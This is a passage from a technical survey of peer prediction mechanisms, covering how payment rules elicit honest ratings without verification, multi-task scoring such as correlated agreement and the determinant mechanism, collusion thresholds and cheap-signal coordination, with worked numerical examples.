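| l | l | −0.767 |

With the logarithmic payments, the cut-off between reporting l and reporting h is a belief of 0.626, and a rater with exactly that belief is indifferent between the two. The randomized equilibria all rely on this indifference. In the second row, for example, a rater who saw l expects a report of h with probability 0.536 + 0.464 × 0.195 = 0.626, so she is willing to randomize too.

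The honest equilibrium ranks third. In the one just above it, the reports still give the designer some information, but raters hide about a fifth of their bad experiences. The equilibrium in the fourth row misleads the designer if he takes the reports at face value, because 76% of raters report h for a bad product and only 55% do for a good one.

The table omits relabelling, which here means swapping h and l, because it is not an equilibrium for this prior. A rater who saw l would have to report h while expecting only 46.4% of her peers to report h. Under every proper scoring rule, the share she must expect before h gives her the higher expected score is above 53.6% here. Relabelling can be an equilibrium of the original mechanism for other priors, particularly when the two signals are about equally common.

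### What reporters can agree on

Raters only have to settle on the same word to give a constant answer. If they also share information, such as the product's price, they can base their answers on it. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, studied payments that depend only on how closely two people's answers match. In the ESP game, for example, two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word for it. Waggoner and Chen showed that such payments elicit common knowledge, which is what both people know, know that the other knows, and so on without end.

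Suppose the designer asks two raters for the probability that the product is good and charges each the squared difference between their answers. The honest answers are 0.654 after h and 0.214 after l. But a rater minimizes her expected charge by giving the average answer she expects from her peer. If the peer is honest, that is 0.527 after h and 0.450 after l. If the peer reasons the same way, the best answers are 0.505 and 0.491. Each round of reasoning multiplies the gap between the two answers by 0.176, so both raters end up at 0.5, the probability before anyone tried the product. If it is common knowledge that both raters can see the price, their answer can depend on the price, but it still won't depend on their experiences.

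Waggoner and Chen proved that a natural reasoning process leads to the common-knowledge answer when the designer asks for an average, though it may not for other questions. They also showed that, without restrictions on how people's information is related, common knowledge is essentially the best that any mechanism without verification can elicit. Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium by assuming such restrictions, for example that the designer knows the prior, but the equilibria based on common knowledge remain.

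### Repairs when the designer knows the prior

The simplest fix is to make the payments sum to zero by charging each rater's score to another rater. Miller and colleagues point out that the raters as a group then cannot gain from colluding. Their average payment is zero whether they all say h or all report honestly. But only honest raters have to try the product, so if trying it takes effort, raters are still better off saying h.

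Jurca and Faltings instead searched by computer for payments that remove the bad equilibria, again comparing each report with several others. According to Kong and colleagues, such payments in most situations leave honesty as the only equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy and nobody randomizes. The payments below achieve this in the running example by comparing each rater's report with those of three others.

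| Number of the three others who report h | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for reporting h | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Payment for reporting l | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the other three raters always say h, a rater earns 0.5 for saying l and nothing for saying h. The same holds with h and l swapped, so neither constant answer is an equilibrium. If the others are honest, a rater who saw h expects 1.01 from reporting h and 0.93 from reporting l, and a rater who saw l expects 1.43 from reporting l and 1.06 from reporting h, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. Relabelling, where every rater reports the opposite of what they saw, is not an equilibrium, because a rater who saw l would still do better to report l.

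These payments don't remove equilibria in which raters randomize. If everyone ignores the product and reports h with probability 0.584, either report earns a rater 1.31 on average, so no rater gains by deviating. Honest raters average 1.16. Jurca and Faltings left the analysis of randomized strategies open. Their method also lacks the simple formula of a scoring rule, and raters may find it hard to see why two matching reports pay 3 and three pay nothing.

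Kong and colleagues keep all the equilibria but change what they pay. They first choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every other equilibrium except the constant answers. For the running example, their formula pays 0.593 if two raters both report h, 1 if both report l, and nothing if they disagree. The higher payment for l makes it less attractive for raters who saw l to sometimes report h, a strategy that paid more than honesty under the logarithmic rule. Honesty now pays 0.437 on average. The two equilibria that pay the most after honesty, in which raters with one signal are honest and the rest sometimes lie, both average 0.426. No rule with payments between 0 and 1 gives honesty a larger lead.

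At this stage, raters who all report l every time still earn the maximum of 1. The second step therefore fines a rater whenever all the other raters give the same report. Her own report doesn't affect the fine, so the fine doesn't change her best reply or the set of equilibria. But raters who all give the same answer always pay it, while honest raters in a large group rarely do. In the running example, the guarantee requires at least 22 raters, and with exactly 22 the formula sets the fine at 0.596.

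| Strategy | Average before the fine | Average after the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Always report l | 1.000 | 0.404 |
| Always report h | 0.593 | −0.003 |
| Honest | 0.437 | 0.427 |
| Honest after l, sometimes report l after h | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Honest after h, sometimes report h after l | 0.426 | 0.406 |

Honesty now pays the most, but only by 0.001. Adding raters can increase this advantage to at most 0.010, about a hundredth of the largest payment. Having to make even a small effort would outweigh it unless the designer scaled up all the payments.

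The repair also requires him to know the prior, and the proof covers only two signals. The repair cannot work with just two raters. It also fails if h and l are equally common, because relabelled reports then look exactly like honest ones and earn the same.

### Relabelling when the prior is unknown

A designer who doesn't know the prior cannot rule out relabelling, even when one signal is more common. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck prove this for every mechanism whose payments depend only on the reports, including mechanisms that ask raters for predictions as well as answers.

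Their proof compares two situations. In the first, the running example's prior applies and raters are honest. In the second, the probabilities of h and l are exchanged in the prior, and raters relabel their signals, reporting h when they see l and l when they see h. The designer cannot tell the situations apart, because each combination of reports occurs as often in one as in the other. The raters also have the same beliefs about one another's reports in both, so they face the same incentives and earn the same payments. If honesty is a strict equilibrium under every prior, relabelling must be a strict equilibrium too.

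Suppose honest raters earn a under the first prior and b under its mirror image. Raters who relabel then earn b under the first prior and a under the mirror image. If a is larger than b, relabelling therefore pays more than honesty under the mirror image. The best a designer can achieve under both priors is for honesty and relabelling to pay the same, as in the Bayesian truth serum.

The argument works only if he knows nothing about the prior. If he knows that h is the more common signal, he can exclude the mirror image, and the proof no longer applies. Relabelling also takes a lot of coordination. With ratings from one to five stars, there are 119 ways to rename the answers, and all the raters have to choose the same one. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such equilibria unnatural and risky for the raters.

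They therefore accept that relabelling pays as much as truth-telling, and try to make every other equilibrium pay less. In their Disagreement Mechanism, each reporter gives an answer and a prediction of the others' answers. Each reporter earns more by agreeing with the others, but the group earns more in total when people with different answers also make different predictions. If reporters coordinate on one answer, those differences disappear and the group's total falls.

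To measure the differences, Kong and Schoenebeck use the Hellinger divergence between two predictions p and q,

Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)².

In the running example, the divergence between the two honest predictions, 0.712 and 0.536, is 0.033. Suppose raters who saw l now report h a fifth of the time and everyone adjusts their predictions to match. The predictions become 0.769 and 0.629, and the divergence falls to 0.024. If everyone reports h, the divergence is zero. Relabelling leaves it at 0.033 because only the names change. Processing two distributions in the same way can never move them further apart, a property called information monotonicity.

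In this mechanism, honest reporting pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all reporters use the same strategy, except those that only relabel the answers. This holds for any finite number of answers and more than three reporters, provided no two answers carry the same information. If "good" and "very good" always occurred in the same ratio whatever a reporter's peer had seen, reporters could merge them without losing information or reducing the group's pay. Equilibria in which reporters use different strategies may pay slightly more than honesty, but this advantage vanishes as the group grows.

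### Which equilibrium learners reach

Ranking equilibria by payment matters most if reporters choose one together. Reporters who never communicate may instead adjust their behaviour gradually as they learn what earns more, and this need not lead them to the highest-paying equilibrium.

Replicator dynamics, a model borrowed from evolutionary biology, describes such adjustment in a large population. If a share xₛ of reporters uses strategy s, that share changes at the rate

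xₛ(uₛ − ū),

where uₛ is the strategy's average payment and ū is the average over the whole population. Strategies that earn more than average spread. Where the population ends up depends on where it starts, and the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction.

Suppose that a share y of the raters in the running example always say h and the rest are honest. The two groups behave differently only after seeing l. A rater who saw l expects her peer to report h with probability 0.536 + 0.464y. Under the logarithmic payments, this reaches the cut-off of 0.626 when y is 0.195, the same number as in the second row of the first table. Honesty spreads to everyone if y starts below 19.5%, while always saying h spreads to everyone if y starts above it. If the dishonest group always says l instead, the tipping point is 12%.

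The payments that Kong and colleagues designed hardly change this, moving the cut-off from 0.626 to 0.628 and the tipping points to 19.8% and 11.8%. The fine doesn't affect these values, because a rater's own report doesn't determine whether she pays it. It makes a constant answer less profitable for the group but gives no individual a reason to abandon it. A higher cut-off would make honesty more robust against raters who always say h, but less robust against those who always say l.

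*Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) compares mechanisms by the size of the basin of attraction of honest reporting. It uses real peer assessments from several massive online courses to estimate how signals are related, and finds newer mechanisms considerably more robust than earlier ones. A large basin makes honesty more likely only if the population could start anywhere. If nearly everyone already gives the top mark, that starting point may lie outside even a large basin.

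Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, modelled individual reporters who learn over a long series of tasks. Learning algorithms are commonly expected to have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do about as well on average as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Feng and colleagues showed that this alone doesn't guarantee honesty. In the original mechanism, for example, if everyone has always said h, no rater would have earned more with another fixed strategy, so nobody has any regret.

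The correlated agreement mechanism scores agreement across many questions instead of one. Under this mechanism, reporters converge to honesty if they use algorithms whose choices depend only on the total rewards each strategy has earned so far. One example is multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards strategies that have done well.

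## Scoring agreement across many questions

When raters report on a single product, the designer cannot tell whether they agree because of what they experienced or because they always say the same thing. The designer can tell if they report on several similar products, because raters who try the products agree more often about the same product than about two different ones, while raters who always say h agree equally often in both cases. A multi-task mechanism bases payments on the difference between these two rates of agreement.

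### Subtracting chance agreement

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced such a payment for questions with two answers. Suppose two raters each report on products A, B and C. The designer secretly picks one product at random, say A, and pays each rater 1 if their reports on A match. The designer then subtracts 1 from each rater's payment if the first rater's report on B matches the second rater's report on C.

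In the running example, two honest raters' reports match with probability 0.625 on the same product and 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 on different products, so their average score is 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08. Raters who always say h gain 1 and lose 1 every time, so they score zero. More generally, a rater whose reports ignore the products averages zero whatever her peer does, because her report is as likely to match her peer's on the same product as on different ones.

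A rater doesn't know which product the designer picked, so each of her reports is equally likely to count in the bonus and in the subtraction. After seeing l, she believes her honest peer has a 0.464 chance of reporting l on the same product and a 0.35 chance of reporting it on another. She therefore expects 0.464 − 0.35 = 0.114 from reporting l and 0.536 − 0.65 = −0.114 from reporting h. After seeing h, she expects 0.062 from reporting h and −0.062 from reporting l.

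Paying for agreement alone put the cut-off between the two reports at a belief of 0.5, below both raters' beliefs. The subtraction moves it to 0.65, the overall share of h reports. This share always lies between the two beliefs because it is their weighted average. The designer gets this share from the other questions, so he only needs to know beforehand that the raters' signals are positively correlated.

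The subtraction also removes the previous section's 19.5% tipping point. If a share y of raters always report h, a rater who saw l expects to lose 0.114 × (1 − y) by reporting h. The loss shrinks as y grows, but it stays positive as long as anyone is honest.

The tipping point returns if trying the products takes effort. When a share y of the raters are lazy, an honest rater's average score is 0.08 × (1 − y), and the payment for that score has to make up for the effort. If the designer scales the payments so that honest raters earn twice the amount needed to do so when everyone is honest, being lazy becomes the better choice once more than half of the raters are lazy.

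Dasgupta and Ghosh focused mainly on effort. In their model, a worker who makes no effort is right half the time, and effort raises her accuracy to a personal maximum. They prove that full effort with honest reports is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more, even if workers differ in ability and treat each question differently. If each question also has some chance of reaching a trusted worker who is honest and right more than half the time, this is essentially the only equilibrium. The designer doesn't need to know who the trusted workers are. But if only 1% of workers are trusted and the rest are lazy, effort earns a hundredth of what it earns among honest workers, so the payments would have to be about a hundred times larger.

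### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, subtracting chance agreement may not be enough. Suppose students grade essays as weak, fair or strong, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The table gives the probability of each pair of grades for the same essay. The number in brackets is that probability minus the probability of the same pair for two different essays, which is the product of the two grades' separate probabilities.

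| | Peer: weak | Peer: fair | Peer: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.14 (+0.05) | 0.12 (+0.03) | 0.04 (−0.08) |
| Fair | 0.12 (+0.03) | 0.14 (+0.05) | 0.04 (−0.08) |
| Strong | 0.04 (−0.08) | 0.04 (−0.08) | 0.32 (+0.16) |

Honest graders score 0.26, the sum of the differences on the diagonal. If they agree to call every weak essay fair, their score also includes the two entries of 0.03, for a total of 0.32. This raises their score because a grader who sees a weak essay thinks her peer is more likely than usual to say fair.

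In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) proved that honest reporting still earns the most under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment if seeing one signal makes it less likely that the peer saw any different one. They checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Neighbouring grades, such as 2 and 3 out of 5, tended to be positively correlated.

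Their correlated agreement mechanism therefore treats two reports as a match whenever the pair's entry in the table of differences is positive. It adds 1 to the score for a match on the same essay and subtracts 1 for a match on two different essays. Weak and fair now count as a match, so honest graders score 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.32.

No other strategy scores higher on average than honest reporting. Whatever rules two graders follow, each pair of signals leads to a pair of reports that either counts as a match or doesn't. Their average score is the sum of the differences for the signal pairs that count. When both graders are honest, only the pairs with positive differences count, so the sum is as large as possible. A grader who ignores the essays scores zero on average because every row and column of differences adds up to zero.

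Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. No combination of strategies scores higher than honesty, and any combination in which someone ignores her signals scores strictly lower. But other strategies that use the signals may tie with honesty. In the example, graders score just as well if they call every weak essay fair, because the two grades match the same reports. About half of the 104 questions had grades that the mechanism could not distinguish in this way.

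Different scores cannot always break the tie, even if the designer knows the whole table and may choose any score for each pair of grades. For honesty to pay more than a strategy in which one grader swaps weak and fair, the scores for the two matching pairs, weak–weak and fair–fair, must add up to more than the scores for the two mixed pairs. But then the graders gain on average if they toss a coin to decide whether both will call every essay they find weak or fair "weak" or both will call it "fair", because this replaces mixed pairs with matching ones. At least one of these two strategies must therefore pay more than honesty.

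The designer needs to know only which entries are positive, so graders may differ in skill as long as every pair has the same pattern of signs. If he doesn't know the signs, he can split the essays into two halves and score each half with signs estimated from the other. Graders then influence the signs, but this hardly helps them, because no choice of signs would let them score more than the sum of the positive entries. With n possible grades, on the order of n³ ln(1/δ) / ε² essays are enough to ensure that, with probability 1 − δ, no strategy scores more than ε above honest grading.

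### Paying for mutual information

The sum of the positive entries measures how far the actual table of reports is from the table that would result if the two reporters' answers were unrelated. Kong and Schoenebeck, whose framework simplified the proof for the Bayesian truth serum, generalized this idea. They pay each reporter the mutual information between her reports and her peer's, which measures the same distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

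Σ Pr(r, t) ln [Pr(r, t) / (Pr(r) Pr(t))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of reports r and t. In the running example, this is 0.015 for honest raters (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

By the data-processing inequality, a case of information monotonicity, a reporter can't raise the mutual information between her reports and her peer's by misreporting or randomizing. For example, a rater who says h for a fifth of her bad experiences lowers it from 0.0152 to 0.0109. The inequality holds whatever strategy her peer uses, because her reports can't contain more information about the peer's reports than her signals do. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy among those that treat all questions alike. Honesty would also be dominant under a flat fee, so the definition in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) adds the requirement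 that honesty pay strictly more than uninformative reporting when the others are honest.

The designer cannot observe these probabilities, and estimates from a few questions can mislead him badly. Suppose he asks about two products and calculates the mutual information directly from the reports. The result is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 if both raters give the two products different answers, and zero otherwise. A rater with an honest peer would expect a score of 0.153 if she is honest but 0.158 if she tosses a coin for each product, because the coin makes her more likely to give two different answers.

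More questions reduce this error, but no finite number removes it. Kong (2026) explains in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that the expected value of any payment based on d pairs of reports is a polynomial of degree at most d in the probabilities of those pairs. Mutual information contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no payment based on a fixed number of questions equals it on average.

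### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that a designer can estimate without bias. For two answers, it is based on the determinant of the joint table,

Pr(h, h) × Pr(l, l) − Pr(h, l) × Pr(l, h).

With honest raters in the running example, the determinant is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. If either rater ignores her signals when reporting, the rows of the table are proportional, so the determinant is zero.

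If a rater reports h with probability a after seeing h and with probability b after seeing l, her strategy multiplies the joint determinant by a − b. This factor is 1 for an honest rater, 0.8 for one who hides a fifth of her bad experiences by reporting h, 0 for one who always reports h, and −1 for one who swaps h and l. With more than two possible answers, the factor is the determinant of her table of reporting probabilities, whose absolute value also never exceeds 1. Garbling therefore cannot increase the square of the joint determinant.

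| Strategies | Dasgupta–Ghosh score | Mutual information | Determinant | Squared determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.080 | 0.0152 | 0.040 | 0.0016 |
| One hides a fifth of bad experiences | 0.064 | 0.0109 | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| One always says h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One swaps h and l | −0.080 | 0.0152 | −0.040 | 0.0016 |
| Both swap h and l | 0.080 | 0.0152 | 0.040 | 0.0016 |

With two answers, the Dasgupta–Ghosh score is exactly twice the determinant, whereas the other mechanism uses the determinant's square. If her peer swaps h and l, an honest rater loses 0.08 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment and would do better to swap too. The swap changes only the determinant's sign, which squaring removes, so under the other mechanism honesty remains a best reply and the designer doesn't need to know whether tastes are similar or opposite.

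Squaring a single estimate would bias the result, because chance errors raise the square on average. Kong's mechanism therefore divides the questions into two batches. It counts how often each pair of answers occurs in each batch, calculates the determinant of each table of counts, and pays the product of the two determinants. Because the batches are independent, the average payment is the product of the determinants' averages. Each batch needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, so with two possible answers, h and l, the mechanism needs at least four questions in total.

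With four questions, a batch contains two products. Its determinant is zero unless each rater gives the two products different answers. In that case, it is 1 if the raters agree on both products and −1 if they disagree on both. For honest raters, the determinant averages 0.08 per batch, so the average payment is 0.08² = 0.0064. The payment is zero about 95% of the time and otherwise 1 or −1, with 1 only slightly more likely, so a rater's earnings are nearly all luck. With the three grades in the earlier example, six essays are enough, but the average payment falls to about 0.00009.

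In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise. They derive the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance for any fixed number of questions, provided there are at least four and each has two possible answers. Unlike Kong's estimate, it doesn't depend on the order of the questions. They also show that the variance can be even lower if the designer sometimes stops before using all the questions.

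### Reporters who look at all the questions together

Kong's proof assumes that reporters apply one rule to every question. But a student grading a stack of essays may adjust her grades to avoid failing everyone. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, examined strategies in which a reporter looks at all her signals before she answers. Honesty remains a best reply as long as her peers apply one rule to every question.

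The proof for four questions shows why. If a rater has the same experience with both products in a batch, she expects zero from that batch whatever she reports, because her peer's reports on the two products are equally likely to differ in either direction. If her experiences differ, she can report them correctly or reverse them. Reporting correctly in both batches is a best choice, although it ties with reversing both.

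This creates a weakness when forming an opinion takes effort. A rater who knows which two products form a batch can try only one of them and report the opposite for the other. If her signals would have differed, both reports are correct, and if they would have been the same, her reports don't affect her payment on average. She therefore expects the same payment as an honest rater for half the work. Kong's analysis covers settings such as restaurant reviews, where people already have their opinions, so it doesn't rule out this strategy.

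Frongillo also shows that two reporters can earn more by coordinating across questions than by answering honestly. If both answer h, l, h, l regardless of the products, each batch has a determinant of 1, so the payment is always 1. In his example, where the two reporters always see the same signal and h and l are equally likely, honest reporters are paid 1/4 on average. In the running example, honest reporters average 0.0064.

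Reporters can exploit Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment with the same pattern. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by showing each reporter the questions in a different random order, so reporters cannot coordinate by position. They prove that reporters who use different rules for different questions then earn no more, on average, than if they used the same mixture of those rules for every question.

### How few questions are enough

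Aznag and colleagues consider payments that must average zero when reports are unrelated and must never rise on average when a report is garbled, whatever the joint probabilities are. They prove that if each question has two possible answers, four questions are the minimum, because with three or fewer the only payment that meets these conditions has an expected value of zero for everyone. With four or five, the squared determinant is the only possibility apart from scaling. With six or more, other payments also meet the conditions.

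In 2026, Kong extended the bound to n answers, showing that 2n questions are necessary and sufficient. If one reporter chooses from a longer list of answers than the other, such as one to five stars when the other answers yes or no, the expected payment to the reporter with the longer list must be zero for any finite number of questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three questions because they assume that signals are positively correlated, while these results allow any relation between signals.

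Four questions are enough for any number of possible answers if the designer only worries about reporters who relabel their answers, ignore their signals or mix the two. On average, Kong's payment for this case equals the sum of the squared differences between the actual table and the table of unrelated answers. In the running example, that is 4 × 0.04² = 0.0064. Aznag and colleagues instead let the number of questions vary at random. They derive a measure from the quadratic scoring rule that can be estimated without bias from no more than three questions on average. This measure falls whenever a reporter garbles her signal in a way that changes what it implies about her peer's. The determinant lacks this property with three or more possible answers, since it can be zero even when the reports are related.

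### Estimating the score that the truth would give

If the questions have correct answers, the designer can use many questions to find out how often a peer is wrong and correct for it. Liu, Wang and Chen's surrogate scoring rules do this. Suppose a rater states a probability p that a product is good, and a proper scoring rule would pay her S(p, good) or S(p, bad) if the truth were known. Her peer says l about 15% of good products and h about 45% of bad ones. The designer pays

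[0.55 S(p, good) − 0.15 S(p, bad)] / 0.40 if the peer reports h,

[0.85 S(p, bad) − 0.45 S(p, good)] / 0.40 if the peer reports l,

where 0.40 is 1 minus the two error rates. If the product is good, the peer reports h with probability 0.85 and l with probability 0.15. Weighted by these probabilities, the S(p, bad) terms cancel and the average is exactly S(p, good). If the product is bad, the average is likewise S(p, bad). The rater therefore has the same incentives as if the designer could check the truth, although her payments vary more.

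If three peers have the same error rates and err independently given a product's quality, the designer can estimate those rates without observing the truth. He needs the share of h reports (0.65), how often two peers both report h (0.4625) and how often all three do (0.353). These numbers leave two solutions for the share of good products and the two error rates, which differ only in which products are labeled good and which bad. To choose between them, he has to know that good products get more h reports. Because he works with estimates, honesty is only approximately dominant, as Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) point out in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*.

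If the designer knows how common good products are, a single question can be enough. Zheng and colleagues describe a mechanism by Kong and Schoenebeck that asks two reporters for the probabilities p and q that they give to each possible state ω, and pays each of them

ln Σ p(ω) q(ω) / μ(ω),

where μ is the prior probability of the state. In the running example, two raters who both saw h state 0.654 and receive ln 1.095 = 0.090. Across all pairs of signals the average is again 0.015, the mutual information. The reporters' signals must be independent once the state is fixed.

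Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) also need only one question, but replace the designer's prior with a third reporter. The three take the roles of source, target and expert. The expert predicts the target's report, then learns the source's report and revises the prediction. The source receives

ln [revised probability / initial probability],

using the probabilities that the expert gave to what the target actually reported. The expert earns a logarithmic score for both predictions and so has a reason to state them honestly.

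Suppose the expert saw h and gives a 0.712 chance that the target will report h. If the source reports l, the expert lowers this to 0.586. The source then earns 0.361 if the target reports l and loses 0.194 if the target reports h. An honest source earns 0.012 on average, which is the mutual information between the source's and target's signals given what the expert already knows. The data-processing inequality applies here too, so the source cannot gain by garbling her signal.

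### What the designer must still assume

Mechanisms that compare answers across questions work only if the questions look alike to reporters before anyone answers them. Suppose one of the products in the running example already has five published reports of h. A rater who has a bad experience with it still believes her peer will report h with probability 0.797, which is above the 0.65 average for the other products. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, her expected payment for reporting h is 0.797 − 0.65 = 0.147, so she hides the bad experience, as she did when the designer paid for agreement alone. Kong notes that reporters may hold different priors, provided they all regard the questions as similar.

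Frongillo notes that the determinant mechanism is generally no longer truthful if signals are continuous and reporters have to round them to a few answers.

Most of these guarantees concern average payments. In the three-product version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, honest raters score below zero about 20% of the time, while raters who always say h never do. Someone who loses a bonus for any score below zero may therefore prefer to always say h. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives at least as high a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given score. It focuses on mechanisms whose scores are averages of simple parts. Miller and colleagues' lottery, in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, also avoids the problem.

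Zheng and colleagues worked out what a designer must know to make honesty a strict equilibrium. For mechanisms that pay for each answer separately, as correlated agreement does, they extend the power diagrams used for a single question. Different signals must still lead to beliefs in different regions, but the regions may now shift with the overall distribution of the peers' reports, just as the cut-off in the running example can shift with the share of h reports. The shift must also be simple enough for the designer to reproduce on average from the peers' reports on the other questions.

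A second result covers every multi-task mechanism. It resembles the relabelling argument of the previous section but concerns a single reporter. If a peer might also report high either 80% or 20% of the time when she reports high, no mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium in both cases, so the designer has to know something that rules one out.

Asking for less information doesn't help either. Suppose two reporters' signals are independent given the state, the designer is unsure how accurate the signals are, and he pays for each answer separately. Zheng and colleagues show that he cannot elicit an average, such as how many months a product is expected to last, unless that average reveals the reporter's probability distribution. The average reveals it when there are only two possible lifetimes, but with three or more he has to ask for the probabilities themselves.

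## Collusion, shared irrelevant cues and spot checks

In a truthful equilibrium, a reporter who lies while everyone else is honest lowers her own expected payment, but reporters who lie together may still gain. A few may agree in advance on what to report, or one may pay another for a convenient answer. Reporters can also coordinate without contact. For instance, students marking essays may all base their marks on length because it is easy to see and each expects the others to use it too.

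### Agreements among some of the reporters

Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, work out how many reporters must collude to benefit. They assume that the colluders agree on a plan before seeing their signals and that everyone else is honest. Honest reporting withstands collusion by groups of up to k members if no such group has a plan under which some member expects to gain and none expects to lose.

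Their analysis covers the original mechanism for two signals, in a version that scores each report against all the others and averages the results. In their example, 100 reporters each see h with probability 2/3. A reporter who saw h assigns probability 0.8 to another reporter having seen h, and one who saw l assigns 0.4. The quadratic rule then gives these payments.

| | Peer reports h | Peer reports l |
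|---|---|---|
| Report h | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Report l | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone is honest, each reporter averages 0.627. A member of a group that always reports h earns 0.92 from each comparison with another member, but averages only 0.52 against honest reporters. In a group of k, she therefore expects

0.52 + 0.40 × (k − 1) / 99.

This comes to 0.625 with 27 members and 0.629 with 28, so the agreement fails to displace honest reporting in groups of up to 27. (The paper's text gives 27 as the size at which the agreement succeeds, but under its theorem 27 is the largest size at which it fails.) An agreement to always report l needs 81 members to succeed.

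In general, the largest group that cannot gain by always reporting h is

⌊(n − 1) × L / D⌋ + 1,

where n is the number of reporters and the brackets mean rounding down. L is what a reporter who saw l expects to lose by reporting h among honest peers, here 0.32. D is how much more a report of h earns when the peer reports h instead of l, here 1.2. Neither depends on n, so the threshold is a roughly constant share of the reporters. Han and colleagues also prove that a smaller group cannot succeed with a subtler plan, such as lying only some of the time.

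In this example, using the logarithmic rule only raises the number of members needed from 28 to 29. The strength of the correlation matters much more than the choice of scoring rule. In the running example, where signals are less closely related, nine raters out of 100 can profit under the logarithmic payments by always reporting h.

A group that small would struggle to keep its members to the agreement, because below the 19.5% tipping point calculated earlier, a member who sees l earns more by breaking it. With 100 raters, the group needs at least 21 members for the agreement to be self-enforcing. Some members may also refuse any plan that costs them money after one of the signals. In Han and colleagues' example, a group of such members needs 45 people.

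These thresholds no longer apply if members can compare signals before they report. Suppose two friends in the running example saw h and l. After comparing signals, both estimate a 0.586 chance that any other rater saw h. This is below the logarithmic rule's cut-off of 0.626, so both do best to report l. Han and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to settings where such conversations are impractical, for example because a website gives workers only 30 seconds per task.

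### Side payments

A group can use side payments to recruit someone who would otherwise lose by joining. The payments given earlier compare each rater's report with three others and so remove constant answers as equilibria. But if there are only four raters, three can agree to always report l and the fourth to always report h. Each of the three then earns 4, because exactly one of her peers reports h, and the fourth earns 0.5. Honest raters average 1.16, so the fourth would refuse to take part without a side payment. If each of the others pays her 1, she gets 3.5 and they keep 3 each. None of them can gain by changing her report, and the designer learns nothing about the product.

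Jurca and Faltings also studied raters who pay one another and raters who coordinate after seeing their signals. Kong and colleagues recount that several equilibria always remain in the second case, even without side payments. Jurca and Faltings left open whether a designer can make honesty the highest-paying equilibrium.

If members can compensate one another, a plan works whenever it raises the group's total payment. The limit of 27 should still hold, because Han and colleagues prove that no plan raises the average payment of a group that small. Even when payments sum to zero over all reporters, some reporters can gain as a group at the expense of the rest.

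### When reporters agree about the wrong thing

A cheap signal is a feature that reporters can easily observe and agree on, but that the designer does not want them to report. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example with essays that are equally likely to be good or bad, well or badly written, and long or short. Quality and writing match in 80% of the essays, while length is unrelated to either. A grader judges quality correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time and length every time.

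Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment subtracts agreement on different essays from agreement on the same essay. The table shows a grader's average score under this payment, depending on which feature she and her peer use to decide whether to call an essay good.

| | Peer goes by quality | Peer goes by writing | Peer goes by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader goes by quality | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Grader goes by writing | 0.096 | 0.32 | 0 |
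| Grader goes by length | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Graders who call every essay good score zero, as the payment intends. But two graders who go by length always agree on the same essay and agree half the time on different essays, so they score 0.50. Graders who judge quality agree on the same essay only 58% of the time and score 0.08. Subtracting the agreement on different essays removes agreement that has nothing to do with the essays, but the designer cannot tell which feature of the essays produced the rest. Kong's determinant mechanism has the same problem. It pays an average of 0.0625 to graders who go by length and 0.0016 to graders who judge quality.

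If length were the only signal graders could observe with little effort, judging quality would at least be an equilibrium, because a grader whose peers judge quality gets nothing by going by length. Adding writing as a signal removes that equilibrium. When her peers judge quality, a grader scores 0.096 by going by the writing and 0.08 by giving her own opinion of the quality. Even if she has already read the essay carefully, her impression of the writing is a better guide to what her peers will say.

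Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that designers cannot avoid this problem by finding a cleverer formula. They consider "universal" mechanisms, which require no knowledge of how the signals are distributed and work for any group of three or more. Suppose such a mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone honestly reports a signal that takes effort to obtain. There could also be a signal with the same distribution that takes no effort. Reporting that signal is then an equilibrium too, and every reporter prefers this equilibrium because it pays the same for less work. Like the earlier argument about relabelling, the proof uses two situations that the designer cannot tell apart. It shows only that every universal mechanism fails in some situations.

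### Spot checks with and without peer scores

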